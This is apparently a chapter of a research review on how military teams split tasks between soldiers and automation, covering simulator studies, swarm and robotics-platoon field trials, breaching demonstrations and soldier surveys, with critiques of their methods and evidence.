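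## Experiments on dividing tasks within a mixed team

An air base that has chosen a mixed team must still decide which tasks go to the people and which to the machines. Several experiments keep both on the team and change only how they share the work. Most of them report an arrangement that lowered somebody's workload, but the total amount of work may not have fallen. A task taken from one operator may pass to a colleague, return to the same operator later as something to check, or go undone. A study can show that work moved only if it measures everyone on the team under each arrangement and finds that one person's workload fell while another's rose, and few studies do this.

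### Calling plays for twelve vehicles

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built IMPACT, a prototype control station from which one operator defends a base with twelve simulated vehicles in the air, on the ground and on the water. IMPACT stands for Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies, where "UxV" means uncrewed vehicles of any kind. The operator works mostly by calling plays, which are short orders that each set off a prepared sequence of actions.

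Suppose a message reports movement near the fuel store. With the interface described in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022), the operator calls the play for air surveillance and selects the building, and software works out the rest. One program recommends a vehicle after comparing factors such as travel time and fuel use. Another plans the best route around no-fly zones. A third monitors the play and warns the operator if the vehicle will be late.

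The operator can also take back more of the work. *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces* (Calhoun, Bartik and colleagues, 2021) reports that the station allows any level of control from manual to fully autonomous, and that the level can differ between vehicles and tasks. For example, she might steer one drone herself around the fuel store while the other eleven vehicles continue their plays.

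*Interface Design for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicles* (Behymer, 2017) reports a test of the station with eight people. Each completed four one-hour trials, using twelve vehicles to respond to a stream of base-defence tasks. They performed better with the IMPACT interface than with a baseline interface, and preferred it. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) concludes that the approach helps operators manage a dozen simulated vehicles effectively.

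The evaluation is better evidence for the interface than for the ratio of one operator to twelve vehicles. Participants had twelve vehicles under both interfaces, so the trials cannot show whether one person with twelve protects a base as well as two people with six each. The incoming tasks also kept participants occupied, so the result is more relevant to busy periods than to quiet ones.

In *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, a smaller study at the US Military Academy at West Point, Aldridge, Errico and colleagues (2025) examined the benefit of higher-level commands. They asked 22 cadets, soldiers and civilians to move four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation. In one condition, participants set a separate waypoint for each robot at each of three lines on the map. In the other, they set one waypoint per line, and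 the robots kept formation by themselves.

| Average result | Robots commanded singly | Robots commanded as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Formation score, out of 12 | 9.45 | 12 |
| Situation-awareness questions answered correctly | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Rated workload (NASA-TLX) | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Time to complete the mission | 4.05 minutes | 4.32 minutes |

Situation awareness and formation were significantly better with the group command, while workload and completion time were similar. Participants may have used the attention they saved to watch the map, which would be a useful shift in their work. The formation score is a poor measure of their performance, though, because the software always held a perfect wedge. The two conditions also used different programs, and participants in the group condition planned before the robots set off, so they had less to do when a researcher asked them a question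 every thirty seconds. Aldridge and colleagues deliberately chose an easy mission, in a straight line over flat ground, so there was little workload to reduce.

### Delegating tasks or assigning them by role

A later IMPACT experiment paired each participant with a teammate who had a separate set of vehicles, and compared two ways of dividing the base-defence tasks between them. In the first, the participant supervised and delegated tasks to the teammate. In the second, each had a role with tasks fixed in advance. The 24 participants each completed four half-hour trials, covering both arrangements at two levels of mission complexity.

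Frost and colleagues report an experiment in which twelve participants worked with a human teammate and twelve with a supposedly autonomous one. A hidden person played the teammate in both groups. This method lets researchers try out a division of work before anyone has written the software for it, but it leaves out the mistakes that real software would make.

Teams with preset roles performed better on every measure and had a lower workload. Preliminary ratings had already shown the same pattern, along with better situation awareness.

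One likely reason is that delegation is itself a task, and the operator has to do it when she is busiest. She has to notice that she is falling behind, choose a task to hand over, and know whether her teammate can do it. Overloaded participants sometimes handed over tasks that the teammate could not do. At the air base, a guard with three alarms on her screen might pass the north gate to a colleague who has no drone free. The colleague would hand it back a minute later, when she has forgotten the details and the intruder has moved.

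These returned tasks are direct evidence that work moved from one team member to another can come back larger. It is less clear how much of the difference between the two arrangements they explain. The lower workload under preset roles is weaker evidence that the total amount of work fell, because participants rated only their own workload. Their ratings would not include any extra work the roles gave the hidden teammate.

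The teammate's supposed identity made no difference to performance, but twelve people per group is too few to establish that the groups were equal. A comparison of that size would miss a true difference of one standard deviation about one time in three. Participants with a human teammate communicated more and rated the teammate as more trustworthy and reliable. A person did the teammate's work in both groups, so part of these differences probably comes from what participants believed about their partner or from how the two could talk to each other. Guards might therefore underrate a capable program when a base first introduces it.

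Preset roles can divide work unevenly when the mix of tasks changes, which a half-hour trial with expected tasks may not reveal. If one guard handles everything in the air and another everything on the ground, an attack by drones alone overloads the first and leaves the second with nothing to do. Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015) compared functional teams, in which each member specialises in one kind of task, with divisional teams, in which each member handles every kind of task for a share of the vehicles. Divisional teams coped better when tasks arrived unpredictably, but they performed worse overall. Their members sometimes duplicated tasks, left vehicles unused and communicated too rarely.

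Tools for sharing information can partly solve these problems. When Gao and colleagues gave teams such tools in a second experiment, duplication and workload fell and performance improved. IMPACT has a comparable tool, the Task Manager, which lists each task with its priority, owner and remaining steps. Participants rated it well, for example 4.46 out of 5 for putting tasks in the right order. But they also wanted to see at a glance how much work they had and how the team had divided it, without opening each task. An operator who lacks that overview is more likely to delegate badly. Frost and colleagues responded with a redesign that sorts tasks into columns by owner and marks finished steps on a bar under each icon. They left testing the redesign to future research.

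### How much of the decision to hand over

Designers also have to choose how much of a single task the software does. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, tested four options with people who monitored four simulated drones. The drones flew along possible convoy routes and photographed soldiers, who each had to be labelled friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of each five-minute mission, the participant had to choose the route with no enemies.

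| Setting | What the software did with each photographed target | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reported it | Chose a label and confirmed it |
| Advice | Suggested a label in a message | Chose a label and confirmed it |
| Consent | Selected a label | Confirmed or changed it |
| Veto | Selected and confirmed a label | Reviewed it if she wished |

Participants identified more targets correctly under the consent and veto settings than under the manual and advice settings, and reported less stress and a lower workload. Advice did not significantly reduce workload compared with the manual setting, and participants rated it the least effective of the four, probably because it gave them a message to read without removing any other step. They spent less effort judging a picture but had to compare their judgment with the software's.

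Moving from advice to consent is a small change, since the software only fills in a menu that the operator would otherwise have filled in herself. It probably helped because the drones reported 24 targets in five minutes, or one every 12.5 seconds. Saving two seconds per target would matter at that rate, but hardly at a fence with one alarm an hour.

The software accounts for part of the higher score under veto. In each mission, the drones missed two of the 26 targets and the software mislabelled two others. An operator who did nothing would therefore have got 22 out of 26 right, or 85 percent, under veto, but none in the manual setting. As in most of the military comparisons of human-only and mixed teams, the experiment had no separate machine-only run, so it is hard to tell what the operator added.

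As the software's share of the decision grew, more participants left its wrong labels uncorrected. The number was highest under veto, where participants also found the fewest of the targets the drones had missed. Checking was their only job in that setting, and the workload score was lower partly because they did not do all of it.

Rebensky and colleagues may have underestimated the problem, or the benefit of having people who resist it. They removed six of the 49 participants because their trust ratings, or the number of photographs they took by hand, were far from the average. Participants who took many photographs themselves were checking the drones, so excluding them could have removed some of the most careful operators. The researchers removed two more participants because of limited English.

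A convoy's safety depends more on the chosen route than on the share of correct labels. In the manual setting, four of the 41 remaining participants chose a wrong route, which sent the convoy towards the enemy. One did so under consent, two under veto and none with advice, although participants disliked the advice setting. These numbers are too small to rank the settings, but they do not match the pattern of the label scores.

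The word "veto" can also mislead here, because the operator in this experiment could change a label after the software had entered it, whereas management by exception lets an operator stop an action before it happens. The difference matters because a guard can still correct a wrong map label a minute later but cannot undo a shot.

Earlier experiments suggest a different division of tasks. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) reviews a simulation by Rovira and others in which participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. Some participants got only information, such as the distances between units. Others got a recommendation, given as a ranked list, the top three options or the single best option.

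Correct recommendations improved accuracy more than information did, and they saved time. When the recommendation was wrong, accuracy fell sharply in all three forms, whereas wrong information did much less harm. The drop was larger with software that was right 80 percent of the time than with software that was right 60 percent, presumably because people had learned to rely on the more accurate software. Crocoll and Coury had found the same difference between information and recommendations in 1990, in a task where people identified and engaged aircraft.

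Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo therefore recommend automating the gathering and analysis of information as far as possible, but automating decisions only moderately unless the software is perfectly reliable. The newer drone study contradicts this less than it seems to, because its main score counts every target equally. On that score, 22 correct labels outweigh two wrong ones, but for an air-defence crew, one friendly aircraft labelled as hostile could matter more than all the other labels.

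### Automation that helps the driver but not the lookout

In a vehicle crew, automation may relieve one person and leave another as busy as before. Stevenson (2025), in *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives*, studied this with 40 teams of six. Each team ran a simulated convoy of three vehicles, with a driver and a lookout in each. The whole team searched for assigned targets, such as a particular vehicle or pedestrian. The lookouts also watched a tablet for matching shapes. This simulated the constant monitoring that military lookouts do.

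Every team completed four 16-minute drives in random order. In one they had no assistance, and in another the vehicles drove themselves. A third gave the lookout in the lead vehicle an object detector, which outlined the target on a screen and sounded an alert. The fourth combined self-driving with the detector. After each drive, participants filled in a revised version of the NASA-TLX, and averaging its six published components for each group gives roughly these scores:

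| Assistance | Drivers | Lookouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 48 |
| Object detector | 40 | 49 |
| Self-driving vehicles | 31 | 48 |
| Both | 33 | 49 |

Self-driving lowered the drivers' workload by about ten points but did not reduce the lookouts' workload. The team's average fell from about 45 to 40, so a commander who saw only that figure might think everyone had benefited.

The lookouts' load did not change, so this result does not show that automation shifts work onto others. The more interesting failure is that the lookouts did not benefit from the drivers' spare capacity. Everyone was supposed to help with the search, and a driver with free hands could have taken over part of it. If any drivers did, it did not make the lookouts feel less busy.

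The tasks may have made it almost impossible to reduce the lookouts' workload. The shapes kept coming whatever the drivers did, and each lookout had to confirm every target personally. Only one lookout in three had the detector. It added an alert but removed no steps, because that person still had to tap the target on its screen in every drive. A detector that handled routine sightings by itself might have reduced the workload, but it might also have led to the kind of unchecked errors that the drone study found.

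The study had 240 participants, far more than most in this field, and random ordering protects it against practice effects. But the participants were mostly young civilians from around Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and only three had served in the armed forces. Stevenson analysed workload and not the number of targets found, so relieved drivers may have improved the search, which would be a gain for a real convoy even if the search felt no easier for anyone else.

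### Moving tasks around a larger crew

Mullins and Fiore tested a decision aid meant to solve this problem by letting crew members exchange tasks. The 28 US soldiers in the test formed two teams, each with two squads of seven. Each squad's three drivers, three gunners and commander operated one crewed combat vehicle and two robotic ones. When the aid detected that a different division of tasks might help, it alerted the crew. The driver of a robotic vehicle could then, for instance, stop driving and keep watch for another vehicle.

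Each team fought ten simulated missions in five days, half of them with the aid. The researchers measured cognitive efficiency as standardised performance minus standardised workload. The first team's average rose from −0.27 to −0.07 with the aid, and the second team's from −0.70 to 0.00. With the aid, both teams' standardised performance was therefore roughly equal to their standardised workload.

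Most of the benefit came from the second team. Its members knew each other less well, and Mullins and Fiore suggest that the aid helps more when a crew has less shared experience. That is plausible, since old colleagues can often tell without an alert when one of them needs help. But a comparison of two teams cannot separate the effect of familiarity from that of other differences, such as the second team's lower starting score, which left it more room to improve.

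The results by role come closest to showing that work moved. Drivers and gunners gained about equally from the aid, while commanders gained much less. Mission duration, the performance part of the score, was the same for everyone on a team, so the commanders' smaller gain must come from workload that fell less than their crews' did, or rose. An alert that a driver could do something more useful gives the commander one more thing to consider.

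However, there were only four commanders, and the difference did not hold up in a statistical model that also allowed the aid's effect to vary between the two teams. The result justifies measuring commanders separately in the next trial, but it is not yet strong enough to guide decisions about staffing a headquarters.

The soldiers' speech is mixed evidence of how they used any spare attention. With the aid, they used more words that signal reflection, and their tone was more positive. Their use of words for what they saw or heard, as in "they are on your left", did not change significantly. More reflective talk may help a crew solve problems, but it does not show that the crew observed more of their surroundings.

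### Adaptive allocation

All the divisions so far have the drawback that someone must choose them in advance or change them by hand. Adaptive allocation lets the system shift tasks during the mission. When a guard becomes overloaded, software might take over labelling camera pictures and return the task to her once the rush is over. The aim is to keep her workload moderate.

The system needs a trigger. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo distinguish triggers based on events, on the operator's performance, on body signals such as heart rate, and on a model that predicts when the operator will be overloaded. A system can also combine them. An event trigger might switch on an aircraft's defences when a missile appears, whatever state the pilot is in. A performance trigger depends on how well the person is doing, so two guards facing the same attack might get different amounts of help.

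In the main experiment, participants identified targets seen by a drone, rerouted a ground robot around obstacles, answered radio messages and watched a map on which icons occasionally changed. In the first condition, they identified all the targets themselves. In the second, a recognition program did this for them from a set point in the mission. In the third, the program came on only if they had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map.

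Before the program came on, the groups noticed changes about equally well. Afterwards, participants with either kind of automation noticed changes better than those working manually, and those with adaptive automation did better than those with the fixed kind. Situation awareness followed the same pattern. Both kinds of automation also lowered workload compared with manual work. Adaptive automation had its advantage over the fixed kind even though it never gave participants more help, and gave some of them none.

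Hilburn and others found something similar when they gave military air traffic controllers software that advised on the best descent path for each aircraft. Pupil and heart measurements indicated lower workload when the advice appeared only in heavy traffic than when it appeared all the time. Advice takes effort to read and check, so it can add more work than it saves when traffic is light.

These results support adaptive allocation in simulations, but they depend on measuring the right thing. In the map experiment, how well people noticed changes triggered the system's help and was also one of the main results, so the researchers judged the system partly by the measure it targeted. A guard who notices every icon on her map might still have stopped listening to the radio, which this measure would not show.

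Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo estimate that performance measures take from tens of seconds to many minutes to register a change. A drone attack may be over before the system detects that the guard is missing things. Measuring performance may also require an extra task, which adds to the load that the system is supposed to reduce. Body signals would show a change sooner, but they often conflict with each other and with what operators report.

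The operator can also lose track of who is doing what. If the software takes over the cameras while she is on the telephone, she may return to a picture that has already been dealt with, or leave one alone because she thinks the software is handling it. The risk grows if the system switches back and forth. Suppose it takes over the cameras when her workload rises above 70 and returns them when her workload falls below 70. Taking them over lowers her workload, so the system returns them at once, and her workload rises again. Returning them only when her workload falls below 40 would stop most of the switching, but she would wait longer to get the task back and know less about it when she did. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, examines how such handoffs affect workload, situation awareness and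 trust.

Letting the operator decide when tasks change hands avoids surprises. Engineers call such a system adaptable rather than adaptive, and IMPACT is an example. But it brings back the problem of the overloaded supervisor, who has to find time to decide what to delegate. The tasks that came back in the IMPACT teammate experiment illustrate this problem. Adaptable systems are therefore more predictable than adaptive ones but create more work for the operator.

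Some designs try to avoid that choice. *Human computer collaboration in adaptive supervisory control* proposes software that monitors both the operator and the mission and can take over incoming tasks, while the operator keeps control of the allocation through a task manager. Starting with new tasks seems sensible, because the operator has not yet built up an understanding of them that would be lost in a handoff. The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate let helicopter crews decide before a mission when automation should step in, and it passed simulator and flight tests in the 1990s.

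German researchers have run trials with helicopter crews using an assistant that steps in when the crew is overloaded. Helicopters are a demanding test because a pilot who is flying low while directing drones cannot put off the flying. The assistant has to recognise both that the crew is overloaded and which task they can hand over. If it takes over the drones when the crew needed help with the radio, it may leave them just as busy and less informed. A trial should therefore record how often the assistant steps in unnecessarily or picks the wrong task. It should also measure both crew members' workload, since help for the pilot may give the commander something new to supervise.

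For protection missions, an event trigger looks more practical than a measure of workload. The base could decide in advance that when radar detects more than five drones, software takes over the routine patrols and the guard keeps the decisions about what to shoot. There is then no need to measure her heart rate or wait for her to make mistakes, and she can practise the change until she expects it. The rule works only for attacks that planners foresaw. If three people cut the fence in different places while the radar shows nothing, she still has to notice that she needs help and ask for it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that early adaptive systems should ask for permission, or announce a change and go ahead unless the operator objects. Both methods require the guard to read a message when she has the least time to do so.

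## Field trials with troops and surveys of soldiers

Field trials include events that simulators usually leave out, such as drones failing to start, unplanned radio link failures and battery changes, along with the people who deal with them. They also cost far more per hour than simulator studies, so most have few participants and no human-only comparison.

### One commander and about 100 robots

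The most thoroughly documented trial comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The programme's final exercise took place in November 2021 at an urban training site at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), who belonged to one of the two teams that built swarms for the programme, conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

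The robots were small drones and wheeled vehicles that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. The commander stood in a room with no view of them, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed the site as a model on a table. The commander might order a survey of a certain building. Software then chose suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. Much of a mission followed a prewritten plan, which the commander started phase by phase. A fan-out calculation does not apply because the commander directed groups of robots.

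The figure of 100 includes simulated robots. On 16 November, when official visitors watched, the team had 91 real vehicles in the launch area. The commander sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, and sent many of them out more than once. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, real and simulated. Fewer than that were working at any one moment, because drone batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and the mock enemy quickly disabled many vehicles.

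In these missions, the swarm searched the site for information, located an important target and tried to capture it, rather than protecting the site. The commander decided when to begin and nearly always had something to do, whereas a guard may wait all night. Printed tags, which the robots read much like barcodes, represented enemies, civilians and bombs. A correctly read tag identified what the robot had found, so the commander never had to decide whether a blurred figure was an intruder or someone allowed to be there. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition might have raised the workload.

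### Half an hour of overload

The researchers divided workload into five components: cognitive, speech, auditory, visual and physical. The commander wore a chest strap that recorded heartbeat, breathing and posture, and a microphone that picked up how much, how fast and how loudly they spoke. A meter on the table measured noise. Neural networks used these signals to estimate the separate components. A program then weighted the components equally to produce an overall score out of 100 every five seconds. A score of 25 or less counted as underload, and 60 or more as overload.

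| Period | Usable estimates | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve recorded shifts | 12,181 | 377 (3.1%) |
| 16 November, while visitors watched | 432 | 70 (16.2%) |
| 16 November, after they left | 1,216 | 57 (4.7%) |
| 17 November, midday, with network failures | 1,250 | 76 (6.1%) |
| 18 November, afternoon, with two commanders | 1,046 | 0 |

At one estimate every five seconds, this is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, and the longest unbroken spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. No estimate fell into the underload range, which is unsurprising for a busy search but is weak evidence about workload on a quiet perimeter.

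The longest spell came on 17 November, when the network kept failing and the commander was trying to get orders through to simulated vehicles, rather than when the most robots were in the air. The other commander felt "red lined" when having to pick vehicles by hand because the software could not be trusted to choose them. On one such occasion, a wrong choice could have launched a real drone near the safety crew. An air base that sets its staffing by the number of robots per guard could therefore have too few guards when the software fails, even with no more robots than usual.

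Adams and colleagues conclude that the commanders completed their missions despite the overload. But they measured only workload as an outcome. They did not compare, for instance, how many targets the swarm found or how many robots it lost in overloaded and normal periods. One commander did not think overload had affected their performance. The other recalled giving orders when the positions on the display were at least half a minute old: "We were flying blind." The overload evidently did not stop the missions, but it may have slowed them or caused more robots to be lost.

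The 3 percent is also a rough figure. The researchers could not measure visual workload because an eye tracker would not fit with the headset. They instead used the average from a model of someone supervising a single large drone, which stayed the same however many robots were on the display. One of the commanders considered vision the largest part of the job, at 35 percent. The overall scores averaged 47. If measuring visual workload properly had added five points to each, roughly 12 percent would have counted as overload, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

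Stress caused errors in the opposite direction by raising the commanders' heart and breathing rates, which made the program overestimate their physical effort. The commanders rated their own workload at an average of only 33 out of 100. The noise meter kept cutting out. It worked in only five shifts, and in those it captured 22 percent of the readings. The researchers filled the gaps with random values around the average.

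### The people around the commander

Both commanders had helped to develop the system since 2017 and used it for several hours a week. An ordinary soldier after a short course would probably be overloaded more often. Colleagues also helped the commanders by laying out the vehicles, changing batteries, watching for accidents and running the software that passed on orders. One person had to walk through the launch area with a device that revived disabled drones. The study did not measure these people's workload, so it supports a ratio of about 100 robots per commander, but not per person involved.

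In the last shift, two commanders split the team's half of the site between them and had 140 real vehicles in the launch area. The researchers used sensors to record only one commander, whose workload stayed in the normal range and who said that sharing the job had lowered it. The other commander reported a higher workload, because they had to tell their colleague what they were doing and work out which of them had caused something near the boundary. The sensor data alone would therefore suggest that adding a second commander had solved the problem, because they did not include this increase.

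### The experimental robotics platoon

The US Army calls units that combine soldiers with robots "human-machine integrated formations". Their main purpose is to have a robot, not a soldier, make first contact with the enemy. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025), an article in the Army's magazine *Infantry*, describes the first such platoon, which an experimental infantry company in Georgia began to set up in September 2023. In March 2024 it fought mock battles in the Californian desert at Project Convergence, a large Army experiment.

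| Part of the platoon | Soldiers | Main robots and weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 4 | Directs the two sections |
| Air section | 5 | A reconnaissance drone, an armed drone and loitering munitions |
| Ground section | 9 | Three armed ground robots, two robot dogs and two small drones |

Each armed ground robot needed two soldiers, one to operate the vehicle and one, the team leader, to fire its gun. The robots were therefore remotely operated and did not free soldiers for other work. The total of 18 reflects the soldiers and equipment the company could get when it organised the platoon, not a measured requirement. Young and Winstead describe the result as the smallest structure thought to be effective.

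They report that the air section had "tremendous success", destroying whole platoons and armoured vehicles before any soldier fired a shot, and that the ground robots drew fire away from soldiers. But they do not say how often either happened, how many robots the platoon lost, or how the same battles went without the platoon. Because the platoon is meant to be added to an infantry battalion, even a clear improvement could have come from the 18 extra soldiers and their weapons.

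The article reports that riflemen often opened fire too early, before the ground robots could absorb the first contact. In those cases the robots worked properly but did not reduce the soldiers' exposure. Something similar could happen at an air base if an impatient patrol reached the fence before the robot that was supposed to inspect it first. Commanders can reduce the problem by training soldiers and robots together, but if the robot is slower than the soldiers, commanders have to choose between speed and safety.

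Radios, drones and robots could also jam one another unless someone planned their frequencies. The ground robots could not go far from their operators without a drone to relay the signal, and Young and Winstead suggest adding an aircraft just for this. It was also hard to keep everything charged. These problems affect durability more than they affect a single attack, and each adds to someone's work. Learning to use the equipment was comparatively easy. Soldiers became proficient in a week and could fix faults after about two, with help from the manufacturers' staff.

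The Army has since planned to field its first operational platoon of this kind in fiscal year 2027. Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years* lists a lower mental and physical burden on troops among the platoon's aims. Whether the burden falls will depend on the work of charging, repairing and coordinating the robots, as well as on the loads the robots carry. Young and Winstead give no workload ratings for the experimental platoon that could serve as a baseline.

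### Breaching obstacles at Fort Bragg

To breach an obstacle, combat engineers open a lane through mines, wire or ditches, often while the enemy is shooting at them. In August 2026 the Army's 20th Engineer Brigade spent two weeks at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, trying out machines that could take over part of this work, in a project called Sandhills 2.0. According to the Army's own account, Allums (2026), in *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield*, soldiers drew routes on a digital map and sent out self-driving trucks to carry out the breach. ("Attritable" means cheap enough to lose.)

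Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026), an outside account, describes Ford F-250 pickups with added sensors and self-driving equipment. One laid a line charge, a long explosive hose that clears a path when it detonates. Small drones took off one after another from a shipping container, while a company's staff used software to help them search aerial pictures for mines. On another pickup, a turret with a 12-gauge shotgun shot down two flying targets.

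The machines plainly worked at least some of the time. The claims about their military value have much less behind them.

| Claim | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| A self-driving truck can place a line charge | Reporters at the range saw and felt the explosion |
| The turret can shoot down small drones | Reporters saw it hit two targets, and the Army says it took seconds |
| Robots make breaching faster | No times, for robots or for crews |
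| Robots reduce the risk to soldiers | No count of how many soldiers were exposed, or for how long |

An engineer who stays behind cover is safer than one who runs up to the wire, as long as the truck works, but it may get stuck in the lane. Suppose a conventional breach exposes eight soldiers for ten minutes, or 80 soldier-minutes. If the truck fails one time in four, and eight soldiers then need 20 minutes in the open to clear it away and finish the job, the average exposure is 40 soldier-minutes, a worthwhile reduction of half. If it fails one time in two, it would not reduce exposure at all. The failure rate is therefore the most important number to get from such a trial, and the Army has not published one.

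It also has not published how many people the machines needed. Soldiers planned the routes and flew the drones, and contractors were on the range with their products. This much expert support is reasonable in a demonstration, which is meant to find faults and improve the equipment. But an engineer unit in combat would have to do the contractors' work itself or do without it.

Sandhills was mostly about attacking, and its main relevance to protection is the turret meant to guard the breaching vehicles against drones. Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, notes that a person had to authorise the turret's fire. This is management by consent, in which many simultaneous targets can overload the operator. The trial had only two targets, on a range where everyone expected them, so it does not show how the operator would do against ten drones or with a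 friendly drone among them.

In July 2026 the Army chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach complex obstacles under fire while their operators stay out of sight. It plans to assess the unit in early 2027, which may provide a better test. To learn whether the robots do the job better, and not only whether they can do it, the Army would also need a conventional engineer unit of the same size to breach the same obstacles against the same defenders. It could then compare times, exposure and failures.

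The Army announced a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command in October 2026, without waiting for the answer. The command is to give priority to autonomous breaching, among other uses, for fielding by fiscal year 2028. Oliverio also reports that two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, argue that autonomy will matter only when a brigade has enough systems to change how the whole brigade fights. If they are right, small trials could underestimate the benefit. Small trials could also underestimate the demand for frequencies, batteries and technicians, which grows with the number of machines.

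### New specialists and old habits

The Army has begun to create jobs for the people these formations need. Lawrence (2026), in *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*, reports that the first ten graduated from a 19-week course at Fort Bragg in October 2026. These warrant officers, the Army's technical experts, learned to write code, build AI skills and use ground robots, drones and electronic-warfare equipment. They advise commanders on how to use robots, and Michael Updike, the programme's architect, said that staffs from brigade level up had lacked this understanding. The job began in the Special Forces, and the Army's acting chief of staff says it is now expanding across the service.

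Flying the drones is a separate new job. Nieberg (2026), in *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*, reports that a base in Arizona trains about 30 tactical drone specialists a week, or some 1,500 a year at that rate. These additional personnel do not necessarily make robots a poor choice, since a few advisers can serve a whole brigade and a drone pilot may be more useful than another rifleman. But a comparison that counts only the soldiers at the front leaves out some of the people the robots require.

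*One Team, One Fight* (Wong, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, examines the difficulties the Army might face in pairing soldiers with algorithms for particular combat tasks. Small units are hard to build even from people alone, and having enough trained people may not make a good team. In the best units, soldiers recognise one another in the dark by outline and walk, and a good staff learns over time what its commander wants. Civilian experience with AI offers some guidance, but the Army would have to adapt it heavily.

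Short trials may underestimate what a practised team could do. But a software update can suddenly change how a robot behaves, and the soldiers would then have to relearn its behaviour. The RAND report recommends ways to overcome such obstacles but does not measure how much these obstacles reduce a unit's performance. To measure this, the Army would have to follow the same units for months, through at least one update.

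### What soldiers asked for

Researchers have also asked soldiers what they want, since soldiers have to work with the machines. The US Army's Armaments Center, which develops weapons, collected answers at demonstrations, exercises and live-fire events between December 2023 and September 2024. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) presents four questionnaires. The last column below gives the margin of error for a random sample of the same size in which half the respondents chose a given answer.

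| Subject | Soldiers | Format | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to engineers on fully autonomous lethal weapons | 88 | 15 open questions | ±10 points |
| Robots on the battlefield | 140 | 10 statements to agree or disagree with | ±8 points |
| How confident an AI must be before a soldier acts on its report | 22 | 18 questions about people, robots and vehicles as targets | ±21 points |
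| The same, under strict and loose rules for opening fire | 10 | 16 questions, as a pilot | ±31 points |

Soldiers most often advised engineers that a weapon should be simple and reliable and should not slow the unit down. They also wanted a way to stop it, such as a kill switch, and a display of what it was doing. One soldier described the main requirement as "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". Soldiers preferred joysticks and console-style controllers, and doubted that voice commands would work in the chaos of battle.

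They saw the weapons mainly as support for soldiers, not as replacements. They suggested using them for scouting, covering fire, carrying loads and clearing routes, though some of their suggestions put an armed robot in front to make the first contact. They also thought a company or higher unit should hold the weapons and lend them to platoons as needed, so that experienced people could oversee them.

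Soldiers wanted to control the use of lethal force without that control being a burden, but the two wishes are hard to satisfy together. Approving every shot gives the most control but takes the most attention, when soldiers have the least to spare. Setting limits beforehand, such as an area or a type of target, takes less attention but requires soldiers to foresee what might go wrong. The answers do not show how much extra work soldiers would accept for a given amount of control, which designers and anyone who wants people to keep control of weapons would need to know. A trial could measure this by giving the same crew both arrangements and recording its workload, speed and mistaken shots.

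The margins of error apply only to random samples, and these samples were not random. The soldiers at the events had been sent to use or watch new weapons. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, an account of the Armaments Center's survey of more than 130 soldiers, adds that the laboratory also distributed the survey online, where people with strong opinions are more likely to respond. The samples may therefore overrepresent enthusiasts or soldiers frustrated by a recent robot breakdown. A larger sample chosen in the same way would narrow the margins without correcting either bias. The four groups probably overlap, so adding them up to 260 soldiers would count some people more than once.

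Still, the open answers are useful as a list of problems to fix. If even five soldiers report that a controller fails in the rain, engineers should look into it. Using the same answers to choose a design is riskier. Soldiers may prefer joysticks because they grew up with game consoles and have never used a good alternative. Preferences can also conflict with performance, as the NeoCITIES teams' ratings did.

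### Trust in weapons that break

The same laboratory tried to measure soldiers' trust. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe six events with a total of 114 soldiers, in groups of 10 to 26. Their questionnaire compared the weapon with a "battle buddy", a fellow soldier, on tasks such as staying hidden, giving covering fire and not hitting friendly troops. These questions are closer to a soldier's concerns than those in a general questionnaire about automation. But when the researchers analysed which answers went together, one group of positively worded trust questions ran in the opposite direction from what they expected. They concluded that the questionnaire might not clearly measure trust, and partly blamed questions that were confusing or asked two things at once.

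In one live-fire event, 18 soldiers used armed drones to drop practice rounds on fixed targets until all three drones had broken. Six others were to fire a gun mounted on a robot dog, but it malfunctioned, and only four managed to adjust the sights and complete a round of practice. Prototypes often break, so these failures do not predict how often a finished weapon would fail. They do show why a trust score means little without a record of what the machine did. A soldier who distrusts a drone after watching it fail has judged it correctly, and trying to raise that soldier's trust would make the team less safe.

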